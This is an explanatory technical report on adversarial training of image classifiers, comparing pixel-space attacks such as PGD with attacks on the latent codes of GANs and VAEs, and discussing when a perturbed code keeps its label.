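# Adversarial training in the latent space of generative models

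## Adversarial training and generative models: the background

Adversarial training is a way of training an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to a class, to give the right answer even when someone has altered a picture to make it fail. During training, a program searches for alterations that raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered pictures with their correct labels. The search usually changes pixels. Since about 2018, researchers have also searched the latent space of a generative model, the space of short numerical codes from which the model makes pictures. A small change to a code can thicken the stroke of a letter or remove the collar from a pullover, while a small change to the pixels adds only faint noise.

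### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one and that a classifier gets wrong, although any person would still put it in the same class. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet had classified correctly. A person cannot see the difference, but the label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Each pixel value moved up or down by the same amount, ε = 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

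The direction comes from the loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel at once by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and called this the fast gradient sign method.

Changes this small have a large effect because they add up. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and sums the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. For a fixed ε, this change grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

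The same authors tried to fix this by training on such images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient-sign images at ε = 0.25 before this training and 17.9% after it. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or higher. Random noise mostly cancels out in the sum, so a network learns little resistance from it, and the training has to use perturbations chosen to cause errors.

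### The min–max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this idea down as a single optimisation problem. For training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i)$$

Here f is the classifier, θ its weights, L the loss, δ a perturbation of the image and S the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In the inner maximization, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and picks for each image the δ in S that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer keeps those perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Training repeats these two steps for each batch.

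If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no perturbation in S can change the network's prediction on it. This guarantee holds only if the attack finds the true maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. The formula also keeps the label yᵢ for every δ in S, which makes sense only if no perturbation in S changes what the image shows.

For pixel attacks, researchers usually take S to be a small ball around zero. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every δ that changes each pixel value by at most ε. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains every δ whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is at most ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, common ℓ∞ radii are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes). An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single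 value by half the brightness range, which these ℓ∞ balls forbid. The ℓ∞ balls allow a slight change to every value, which on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard search inside the ball. In the ℓ∞ case it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the original image.
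2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if any pixel now lies further than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest allowed value. Then return to the second step.

For the ℓ2 ball, PGD usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it grows longer. The number in a name such as PGD-50 is the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Without projection, these steps could change a pixel by 14 levels, but projection limits the change to 8. Because it takes seven attack steps for each weight update, this training also needs several times as much computation as ordinary training.

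Madry et al. tested how much PGD's result depends on its random starting point. For each of a handful of images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 points, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that PGD gets close to the highest loss a gradient-based search can find, though, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. At large ε, networks trained only on images from the one-step fast gradient sign method showed no resistance to PGD.

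Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a particular attack, which has to be stated because the result depends on it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

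Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into the error on clean images and a boundary error, which is the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, minimises a loss with one term for each part. The second term penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, and a parameter sets the balance between the two terms.

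### Generators, codes and manifolds

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a latent code z into an image. The code is a short vector of random numbers drawn from a fixed probability distribution, the prior, which is usually a normal distribution. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) After training, one can discard the discriminator and generate a new image by sampling a code from the prior and passing it through G.

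Unlike a GAN, a variational autoencoder (VAE) provides a direct way to get from an image back to its code. It trains an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, together with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. A penalty during training keeps the codes close to the prior, so that codes sampled from the prior also decode into plausible images. The decoder does the same job as a GAN's generator, so "generator" here refers to both. A VAE-GAN is a VAE with a discriminator added, which generally makes the decoded images sharper. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) trained one VAE-GAN for each class, with codes of only ten numbers, compared with 784 pixels per image in their letter and clothing data sets.

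Ten numbers can describe much of a 784-pixel image, which is an instance of the manifold assumption. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. The assumption is that real images lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, and that moving along this surface changes things like position, slant or lighting. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* that "manifold" is used more loosely here than in mathematics.

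Nobody knows the data manifold of ordinary photographs. Researchers can know the manifold when they build the images themselves, as Stutz and colleagues did by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts. Otherwise, they train a generator and use the set of all images it can produce, the learned manifold, as an approximation. This set can miss real images and contain unrealistic ones. Stutz and colleagues found unrealistic images even with their letters, where some perturbed latent codes decoded into a misshapen "A". On photographs of faces, the quality of their VAE-GAN clearly limited what they could generate. Lin and colleagues avoided the mismatch by replacing each photograph with the closest image their generator could make. This makes the two manifolds coincide, but the resulting images only approximate the original photographs.

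With a generator, the attacker in the min–max game can perturb the latent code, which the generator then maps to pixels. This is a latent attack, and training on the resulting images is latent training, in contrast to pixel training. Surveys sometimes use the term more broadly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, count any manipulation of a network's internal representations as a latent-space attack, with or without a generator.

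### Two weaknesses of pixel training

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) judge that pixel training remains one of the most effective defences known. It also still lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. He compared each model's clean accuracy with published figures for ordinary training. In the table below, the gaps cover only models for which he had a figure for exactly the same architecture, while the two mean accuracies cover every model in the row.

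| Images and perturbation set | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap in clean accuracy, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points (30 models) |

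The averages don't show how much the best models have improved. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ group reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, up from 87.3% and 45.8% in 2017, even though it was tested against a stronger attack. However, none of the models is newer than 2024. Bunzel also took the figures for ordinary training from papers and model libraries without retraining anything, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

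Researchers disagree about whether a robust classifier must be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy problem in which it must. The true class alternates along a line in stretches of length ε, so a classifier that is right everywhere fails when an attacker shifts a point by ε, and the most robust classifier gives one answer everywhere and is wrong half the time. But in that problem the shifted point actually belongs to the other class. Stutz and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier argument of the same type, and held that a classifier can be both robust and accurate with enough training data. Another explanation for the loss of accuracy, which *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes to Nakkiran, is that the classifiers in use are too simple for the harder task. This fits the 2017 experiments, in which small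 networks trained against PGD ended up predicting a single class for every image and larger ones did not.

Wang and colleagues found signs that some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. They identified the CIFAR-10 training images that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength could already push into a wrong class. Weakening the attack on these images during training changed clean accuracy but barely affected robustness, whereas weakening it on the other images reduced robustness considerably.

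The second weakness is poor protection against unseen attacks, meaning kinds of attack not used in training. The min–max objective constrains the classifier only inside S, but an attacker can go outside it. Summing up the evidence in 2020, Lin and colleagues listed imperceptible colour shifts, image filters and attacks along the data manifold as ways to fool classifiers trained on pixel attacks. However, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on ℓ∞ attacks, kept considerable resistance to ℓ2 attacks, though its accuracy dropped sharply once the ℓ∞ radius slightly exceeded the one used in training.

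*Generalist++* (2025) reports that after standard pixel training, a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, correctly classified 75.20% of the images in CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 pictures with corruptions absent from the training. Nobody chose those corruptions to fool this particular network, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who did.

Latent training looked like a possible answer to both problems. Its perturbed images stay on the learned manifold, whereas Stutz and colleagues found that pixel attacks tend to leave the data manifold. Lin and colleagues also hoped that changes to the codes would steer a classifier towards meaningful features. This report should help the reader judge whether latent training recovers the accuracy lost in pixel training, which attacks it stops, and what combining the two kinds of training adds. It should also show which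 results carry over to ordinary photographs, since much of the evidence comes from small or generated images. Latent training assumes that a perturbed code still produces an image of the same class, which a small distance between two codes does not by itself ensure.

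## What a perturbation of a latent code is

A latent attack needs a code to perturb, but a training set contains images. The attacker therefore starts with inversion: finding a code z whose generated image G(z) comes as close as possible to the given image x. The attacker then adds a small vector λ to the code and searches for the λ that raises the classifier's loss most:

$$\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f_\theta(G(z+\lambda)),\, y)$$

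Under this bound, no entry of the code may change by more than η. The classifier f, its loss L and the label y are the same as in a pixel attack, but the attacker can change fewer values, only ten in the VAE-GANs of Stutz and colleagues. They also required every entry of z + λ to stay between −2 and 2, which keeps the code in the range that the prior covers. The attacker doesn't need to check that pixel values stay valid, because the generator produces only valid ones.

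Latent training puts this search inside the min–max objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda)),\, y_i)$$

In pixel training, the perturbation set S is the same ball for every image, but in latent training the set of reachable images depends on the generator and on where zᵢ lies in its latent space.

### The algorithm and its cost

With PGD as the search, latent training runs as follows:

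1. Before training, find a code zᵢ for every training image xᵢ and store it with the label yᵢ.
2. Take a batch of codes and start each λ at zero or at a random point within the bound.
3. Decode z + λ into an image, run the classifier on it and compute the loss for the correct label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels by going backward through the classifier, then continue backward through the generator to get the gradient with respect to λ.
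5. Take one PGD step on λ, with η as the limit for each entry, and return to the third step until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Decode the final code and update the classifier's weights on that image with the original label. The generator's weights never change.

The fourth step makes latent training take more compute than pixel training. Over K attack steps, the program runs the generator forward and backward K times, then forward once more to make the final image. If a pass through the generator takes as much compute as one through the classifier, this roughly doubles the compute needed for adversarial training. The program must also keep the generator's intermediate values in memory until the backward pass. Lin and colleagues used five attack steps, and a single step in one variant. Stutz and colleagues could use 40 because their classifiers had only three or four convolutional layers.

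Stutz and colleagues trained their classifier on batches in which half the images were clean, whereas the objective of Lin and colleagues contains only attacked images.

### Two ways to invert an image

A trained encoder finds an image's latent code in a single forward pass, which is fast, but nothing corrects an inaccurate code for a particular image. Stutz and colleagues trained their encoder together with the decoder and discriminator of the VAE-GAN. A weight balances the reconstruction error, measured in absolute pixel differences, against the usual VAE penalty on the codes. A weight of 2.5 suited most of their handwritten characters, but the digit "1" needed 5.6.

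A plain GAN has no encoder, so Lin and colleagues searched for each code by optimisation. Their generator was StyleGAN, which has two parts. A mapping network turns the random code z into a second code w, and a synthesis network g turns w into an image. They inverted and attacked w, because g curves less as a function of w and is easier to invert. For each photograph xᵢ they solved

$$w_i = \arg\min_w \; \mathrm{LPIPS}(g(w), x_i) + \|g(w) - x_i\|_1$$

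LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares a pretrained image network's activations on two pictures, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. The second term is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Every image needs its own search, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the generator. Lin and colleagues ran this search for 76,680 images. The codes can be stored, so the search is needed only once per image.

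Neither method gives a perfect copy. Even with λ = 0 the classifier sees G(z) instead of x, so the full difference between the training image and the original has two parts:

$$G(z+\lambda) - x = [G(z) - x] + [G(z+\lambda) - G(z)]$$

The bound η limits the change to the code, which affects only the second bracket. If the generator blurs a face, the blur remains at any value of η. Lin and colleagues removed the first bracket for their projected ImageNet photographs by treating G(z) as the original.

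### What η fixes and what it leaves open

For a given generator and a given code, η fixes which codes the attacker may try, and a larger η can only add images to the reachable set. It does not fix how far the image may move. Take a toy generator that turns two code numbers into an "image" of two pixels:

$$G(z_1, z_2) = (10\,z_1,\; 0.1\,z_2)$$

With η = 0.1, the attacker can move the first pixel by up to 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the second by up to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the first change can turn black into white, and nobody would see the second. Both changes use the full η.

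The units of the code are also partly arbitrary. If we replace z₁ by u = 10z₁, the generator becomes (u, 0.1z₂) and produces the same images, but η = 0.1 now moves the first pixel by at most 0.1. A VAE limits this freedom because its training penalty keeps the codes close to a normal distribution of fixed width. Even then, rotating all the codes would leave that distribution unchanged but change which images the bound on individual entries allows. With ten code numbers and η = 0.3, a perturbation along one axis has a length of at most 0.3, while one that changes all ten entries can reach 0.95.

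For a real generator, the Jacobian J(z) takes the place of the factors 10 and 0.1. This is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every code number. For small λ,

$$G(z+\lambda) \approx G(z) + J(z)\,\lambda$$

The singular values of J(z) are the factors by which it stretches different directions of the latent space. Moving the code a distance η along a direction with singular value σ moves the image by about ση in Euclidean distance. In the toy case the singular values are 10 and 0.1 everywhere. In a neural network they vary with z, so the same η can allow a large change to one training image and a tiny change to another.

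The Jacobian also affects the direction of the attack, because the backward pass through the generator multiplies the pixel gradient by the transpose of J(z). If both pixels of the toy image have the same gradient, an attack that steps along the code gradient changes z₁ a hundred times as much as z₂, and the first pixel ten thousand times as much as the second. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient changes z₁ and z₂ equally.

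This is why published values of η aren't comparable across generators. Stutz and colleagues used 0.3 and Lin and colleagues used 0.02. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used 1 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, values chosen by the quality of the generated images. They also observed that a latent attack can produce images far from the originals, because a generator can turn a small code change into a large image change.

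To fix this, they replaced the generator with a linear map. For each class, they computed the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most, and let the attacker combine only those directions. The directions are perpendicular and of unit length, so every singular value of the map is 1, and a code change of length 0.5 produces a pixel change of length 0.5. This makes the radius meaningful again, but it also removes what made latent attacks interesting, because the attacker can now reach only a slice of the ordinary ℓ2 ball.

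Even when the code numbers have known meanings, a single η can restrict some much more than others relative to their ranges. Stutz and colleagues shifted their font letters by −0.2 to 0.2 and rotated them by up to 90 degrees (1.57 radians) either way. A radius of 0.3 applied directly to these numbers would let an attacker shift a centred letter anywhere in its range but turn it by only 17 degrees.

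*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) tests how sensitive trained decoders are to small code changes, with no classifier involved. Lu and Chen trained VAEs with codes of 10, 30 and 128 numbers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces). For each code, they used ten steps of PGD to search for the nearby code whose decoded image differed most from the original reconstruction. As the Euclidean radius grew from 0 to 1, or to 2 for the faces, two measures of image similarity worsened on all three data sets, and the decoded pictures became clearly different. Autoencoders trained without random sampling of the codes were more robust than VAEs.

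Lu and Chen suggest two reasons for the weakness. Too little training data can leave holes in the latent space, where codes decode to poor images, and codes that are rare under the prior also tend to decode badly. Their attack looks for the most damaging direction, so it indicates the most a decoder stretches a perturbation, not the typical amount. They measured only image similarity, so their results don't show how often a changed picture belongs to a different class.

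### Choosing the ball so that it contains the wanted changes

One can also train the generator so that the contents of a ball of codes are known, rather than training it first and choosing η afterwards. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) does this for changes that people can photograph or simulate but not easily write as a formula, such as fog or a change of lighting. The method needs pairs of images, a clean x and a perturbed version x̃.

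The model is a conditional VAE, a VAE whose networks receive an extra input. Here that input is the clean image. The encoder sees x and x̃ and produces a code for the change between them. The decoder g receives this code together with x and rebuilds x̃. Because the decoder has the clean image in front of it, the code only has to describe the perturbation. No inversion of x is necessary, and the blur typical of VAEs mostly disappears. A further network, which sees only x, predicts the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of plausible codes. The learned perturbation set is

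$$S(x) = \{\, g(\mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,u,\; x) : \|u\|_2 \le \eta \,\}$$

Wong and Kolter want such a set to have two properties. The necessary subset property requires that for each real pair some image in S(x) lies within a small error of x̃, so that the set doesn't miss the perturbations it should contain. Sufficient likelihood requires that the real x̃ has at least a certain average likelihood when codes are sampled from the prior inside the ball. An attacker needs the first property, and anyone sampling extra training images needs the second.

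They proved that training a conditional VAE well enough gives both. Let E be the average squared error when the decoder rebuilds x̃ from the encoder's codes. Let r be the radius that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Then the ball contains a code with a squared error of at most E/(1 − α), provided that

$$\eta = B\,r + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}$$

Here Kᵢ bounds the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the prior in the i-th code number, and B is a constant that depends on these bounds and falls to 1 as they approach 0. At least one code within r of the encoder's mean must have an error of at most E/(1 − α), because otherwise the average would exceed E. The formula for η accounts for measuring distance from the prior's mean instead of the encoder's. For the second property, they bounded the average error over the whole ball by the same quantity times a factor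 that grows exponentially with the mismatch. They note that real VAEs may never reach the ideal limit where both the error and the mismatch are zero.

Neither theorem limits how far the worst image in the ball can be from a real perturbation. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the function's average tends to zero while its maximum grows without bound. They measured a milder gap on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the error was 0.005 at the encoder's code, 0.029 on average over the ball and 0.17 at the worst code that PGD found. They do not regard a large worst-case error as a defect in itself, since some wanted sets, such as rotations of a digit, contain images that differ greatly from one another. But the theorems do not guarantee that every image in the ball is a legitimate training example.

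In the same measurements, refining the encoder's code with 50 PGD steps cut the error from 0.29 to 0.11 for rotated, scaled and shifted MNIST digits. It did not reduce the error for the CIFAR-10 corruptions (0.006 after refinement).

Wong and Kolter set the ball's radius to the largest distance between the prior's mean and the encoder's mean over a held-out set of pairs, which was 28 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions. Half of the corrupted images had codes within 3.9, so the ball is much larger than necessary for most of them, but Wong and Kolter preferred a set that is too large to one that leaves out real perturbations. A ball of radius 5 includes all the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow.

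Training used seven PGD steps on the codes with an ℓ2 bound. On one graphics card, the VAE took 22 hours to train and the classifier took 28. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The corrupted images contain 12 kinds of corruption that were also in the VAE's training data, and the held-out column has three others. The last two columns give robust accuracy against PGD on the codes.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Held-out corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
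|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images added | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Codes sampled from the ball | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Codes attacked within the ball | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| Pixel training (ℓ∞) | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

As Wong and Kolter acknowledge, the comparison with pixel training is uneven because that classifier was never trained on corrupted images. The attacks in the last two columns also used the same VAE as the training, so they test robustness to the learned set, not to corruption in general. The held-out corruptions are better evidence, and on those, training on attacked codes did about as well as training on sampled ones. In a second experiment, on labelling the materials in photographs of rooms under changing light, training with the learned set gave lower accuracy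 than plain augmentation on ordinary test images (41.7% against 45.2%) and higher accuracy only under attack (35.4% against 27.1% at the largest radius).

### Methods that resemble latent training

In work on language models, "latent adversarial training" means perturbing a network's hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and training the network to behave well anyway. This involves no generator, and the perturbed activations may not correspond to any text a user could type. Image classifiers can be trained the same way, and Lu and Chen mention a single-step version that takes its perturbation from the gradient at a hidden layer. In the latent training this report covers, a generator turns every perturbed code into an image before the classifier sees it, so a person can look at the image and judge whether its label still holds.

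*Manifold Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposed "Manifold Adversarial Training", whose name is also misleading because the method perturbs pixels, not a latent code. It looks for the pixel change that most disturbs the classifier's last hidden layer, then trains the network to keep that layer stable. The manifold is a description of the classifier's own features, with one cluster per class.

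Projection defences use a generator at test time. The defender inverts each incoming image, replaces it with the nearest generated image and classifies the replacement, hoping that inversion discards the attacker's noise. Latent adversarial training uses the generator only during training, and test images go straight to the classifier. When Stutz and colleagues projected pixel-attacked images of font letters onto the known manifold, they almost always recovered the original, but they fixed the font and class at their true values during the search, which a defender would not know. Projection also cannot remove a latent attack, because the attacked images already lie on the learned manifold.

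A generator can also supply more training data from codes chosen without searching for a high loss. How much the search matters seems to depend on the data. Stutz and colleagues found random code perturbations ineffective on their font letters and on handwritten characters. In Wong and Kolter's experiment, random codes gave almost all of the gain on ordinary and corrupted test images, and the attack mattered mainly at the larger radius, where it added 12 points of robust accuracy. Their sampled codes decode into fog and blur, which the test images also contain, so random sampling had an advantage that it lacks with a general-purpose generator.

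## Whether a perturbed code keeps its label

Closing the lower loop of a handwritten 5 turns it into a 6, and a generator trained on digits can produce the shapes in between. If a latent attack moves the code for a 5 far enough, the decoded image is a clear 6. Latent adversarial training still labels this image "5" and trains the classifier to give that label more probability, so the classifier learns an error.

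An attack on a code labeled 5 is more likely than random sampling to produce an image of another digit. It searches for a high loss on the label 5, and an accurate classifier has a high loss on exactly the images that show other digits. The more accurate the classifier, the more often the attack has to change the digit to succeed.

Pixel perturbations in adversarial training rarely change an image's correct label, because a change of 8/255 per pixel leaves the content of a photograph intact. Limiting the change to a latent code does not guarantee that the label still holds, because a small change to the code can change the image a lot. Mislabelled images also distort tests. If a latent attack turns an image into a genuine 6 but the image keeps its old label, a classifier that answers "6" is counted as wrong, so its measured robust accuracy is too low.

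### When a perturbed image is a valid example

Stutz and colleagues wrote the missing condition into their definition. A perturbed version x̃ of an image with label y is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other class } y'$$

Here f(x̃) is the class the classifier predicts, and the posterior p(y | x̃) is the probability that x̃ belongs to class y under the true data distribution. So the classifier must be wrong while the original label is still the most probable one. A training image needs to meet only the second condition, because a correctly labeled image does no harm even if the classifier already gets it right.

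Their simplest test case has two equally common classes on a line, with every member of class 1 at 0 and every member of class −1 at ε. A threshold halfway between the points classifies everything correctly. An attacker who may shift a point by ε can move a class 1 point from 0 to ε, where the classifier outputs −1. If a point keeps its original label wherever the attacker moves it, as in the usual min–max objective, such shifts succeed on every point and robust accuracy is zero. But the posterior at ε is 0 for class 1 and 1 for class −1, so by the definition above, the classifier is correct and the attacker has not produced an adversarial example.

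Stutz and colleagues used the same reasoning against Tsipras and colleagues, who had argued in 2018 that on some data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In the two-dimensional version that Stutz and colleagues analysed, the label is 1 or −1. The first number of each data point equals the label with probability p. The second comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at m times the label. The attacker may shift the second number by 2m, which turns a typical value for one class into a typical value for the other.

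An attacker can change the true label of a class 1 point by moving its second number from m to −m. With p = 0.9 and m = 3, the values in the paper's illustration, class −1 is then about 600 million times as probable as class 1 if the first number is −1. If the first number is 1, which is evidence for class 1, class −1 is still about 7 million times as probable.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which holds for labels that stay fixed inside the ball. Stutz and colleagues acknowledged that definitions other than theirs may lead to other conclusions. Someone who wants the output to stay constant under every shift of size ε can reasonably call the two-point classifier fragile. For latent training, though, the fixed-label view is little help, because the classifier learns from the image the generator produces, and the label has to be right for that image.

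The definition relies on a posterior that exists only where the data distribution has nonzero probability, and Stutz and colleagues left a more general version to future work. The definition therefore doesn't apply to noisy pixel attacks, which they believe have zero probability under that distribution, or to images that only an imperfect generator would make. The posterior for real photographs is also unknown. In practice, researchers have to build the condition into the attack or ask people to look at the results.

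### One generator per class

Stutz and colleagues built it in, using four data sets.

| Data set | Content | Training images | Test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Synthetic letters, 28 × 28 pixels | 960,000 | 40,000 | 10 |
| EMNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 | 240,000 | 40,000 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pictures of clothing, 28 × 28 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| CelebA | Photographs of faces, 56 × 48 | 182,000 | 20,000 | 2 (male, female) |

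FONTS, the set of font letters whose manifold is known, covers the letters A to J. A program transformed each letter of each font 112 times at random. The code of an image consists of its class, its font and six transformation numbers. Because the program is differentiable, an attack can follow the gradient back to those six numbers and change them without changing the class. An A therefore keeps its label by construction, but the image may still look like another letter. For example, a capital I with long serifs, turned by 90 degrees, can look much like an H.

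The other three sets have no known manifold, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. They did the same on FONTS for comparison, making 32 models in all. To attack a 5, they used an encoder and a decoder trained only on 5s. On 2,500 test images, the attack with η = 0.3 mostly made changes that a person would accept, such as bolder strokes or an 8 without its tail.

In tests the search stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, but in training it ran for all 40 steps, which can move an image further than needed to change the class. Stopping early in training made little difference to latent training. This suggests that overshooting did little harm as long as the generator was trained on only one class.

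Even so, a generator for one class doesn't fully satisfy the definition. If all classes are equally common, 5 stays the most probable label only if the image is more typical of 5s than of 6s. A generator trained on 5s makes images that are plausible as 5s, but it has no information about 6s, so it could produce an ambiguous shape that people write for both digits. This probably matters little on clean data sets with well-separated classes, but it matters more where the classes overlap.

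### One generator for all classes

Stutz and colleagues also trained VAE-GANs on all classes together. The codes for 5s and 6s then share one latent space, and even a small perturbation can move an image near the border between them into the other class. They reduced the perturbation radius η from 0.3 to 0.1 to compensate, but some attacked EMNIST digits still changed class.

Latent training with these generators gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training on both FONTS and EMNIST, whereas the class-specific generators had raised it. Stutz and colleagues attributed the drop to changed labels. Their published images include examples of label changes, which fits this explanation, but they didn't count how often labels changed. The two versions of latent training also used different radii and generators, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

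To keep a perturbed code from changing class, researchers can train one generator per class or a single conditional generator, which receives the label along with the code. Xiao and colleagues used conditional GANs and VAEs. On ImageNet, a conditional generator avoids training 1,000 separate models, each on a thousandth of the data. However, it needs a label for every image it trains on or inverts, and a perturbed code keeps its label only as reliably as the generator produces images of the class it is given.

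A smaller radius takes no extra work to implement, but it weakens the attack, and you can't tell from the radius alone whether it is small enough to preserve the label. Xiao and colleagues chose their radius by the quality of the generated images, but a high-quality image can still have the wrong label, as when a perturbation turns a 5 into a sharp 6.

Stutz and colleagues also tried a version without a generator, in which the attacker shifts, shears, scales or rotates the training image directly. The image keeps its label because these changes are known not to alter the class, at least when the rotation angle is small (a 6 turned upside down is a 9). The method can only use changes that someone has specified.

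### Attacking only what does not carry the class

A generator offers a way to use that kind of knowledge for changes nobody can write down. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, split the code into a part z∥ that may determine the label and a part z⊥ that does not. They assumed that

$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

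which means that once z∥ is known, z⊥ adds no information about the class. If this holds, the attacker can replace z⊥ with that of a completely different image and the label remains correct. The method, AdvMix, needs no small radius around the original code.

For the split they relied on StyleGAN, which feeds its second code into the image at several resolutions. The coarse levels affect things like pose, and the fine levels mostly affect colour. Gowal and colleagues kept the coarse levels of each photograph and attacked the fine ones:

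1. Invert the photograph. Many StyleGAN codes decode into the same image and only some of them mix well with other codes, so an extra term in the search favours the ones that do.
2. Sample a random code and take its fine levels.
3. Combine them with the photograph's coarse levels, then adjust the fine levels with seven gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss, moving no entry by more than 0.03 from the random start.
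4. Repeat from up to five random codes and train on the worst image found, with the original label.

The CelebA experiments used classifiers trained on four facial attributes. The table shows the results for smiling, in per cent. In the last column, the attacker used the same StyleGAN as in training but searched harder, taking 20 gradient steps from each of ten random codes. Random mixing means replacing the fine levels without any search.

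| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack on the fine levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22 | 18.60 |
| Pixel training, ε = 4/255 | 91.11 | 60.93 |
| Pixel training, ε = 8/255 | 89.29 | 56.19 |
| Random mixing | 90.36 | 23.51 |
| AdvMix | 92.29 | 74.55 |

AdvMix raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points over ordinary training on all four attributes, while random mixing lowered it on one. AdvMix's gain is indirect evidence that the perturbed codes kept their labels, since training on many wrong labels would normally lower clean accuracy. The last column is weaker evidence, because a label change would affect the training images and the attacked test images in the same way.

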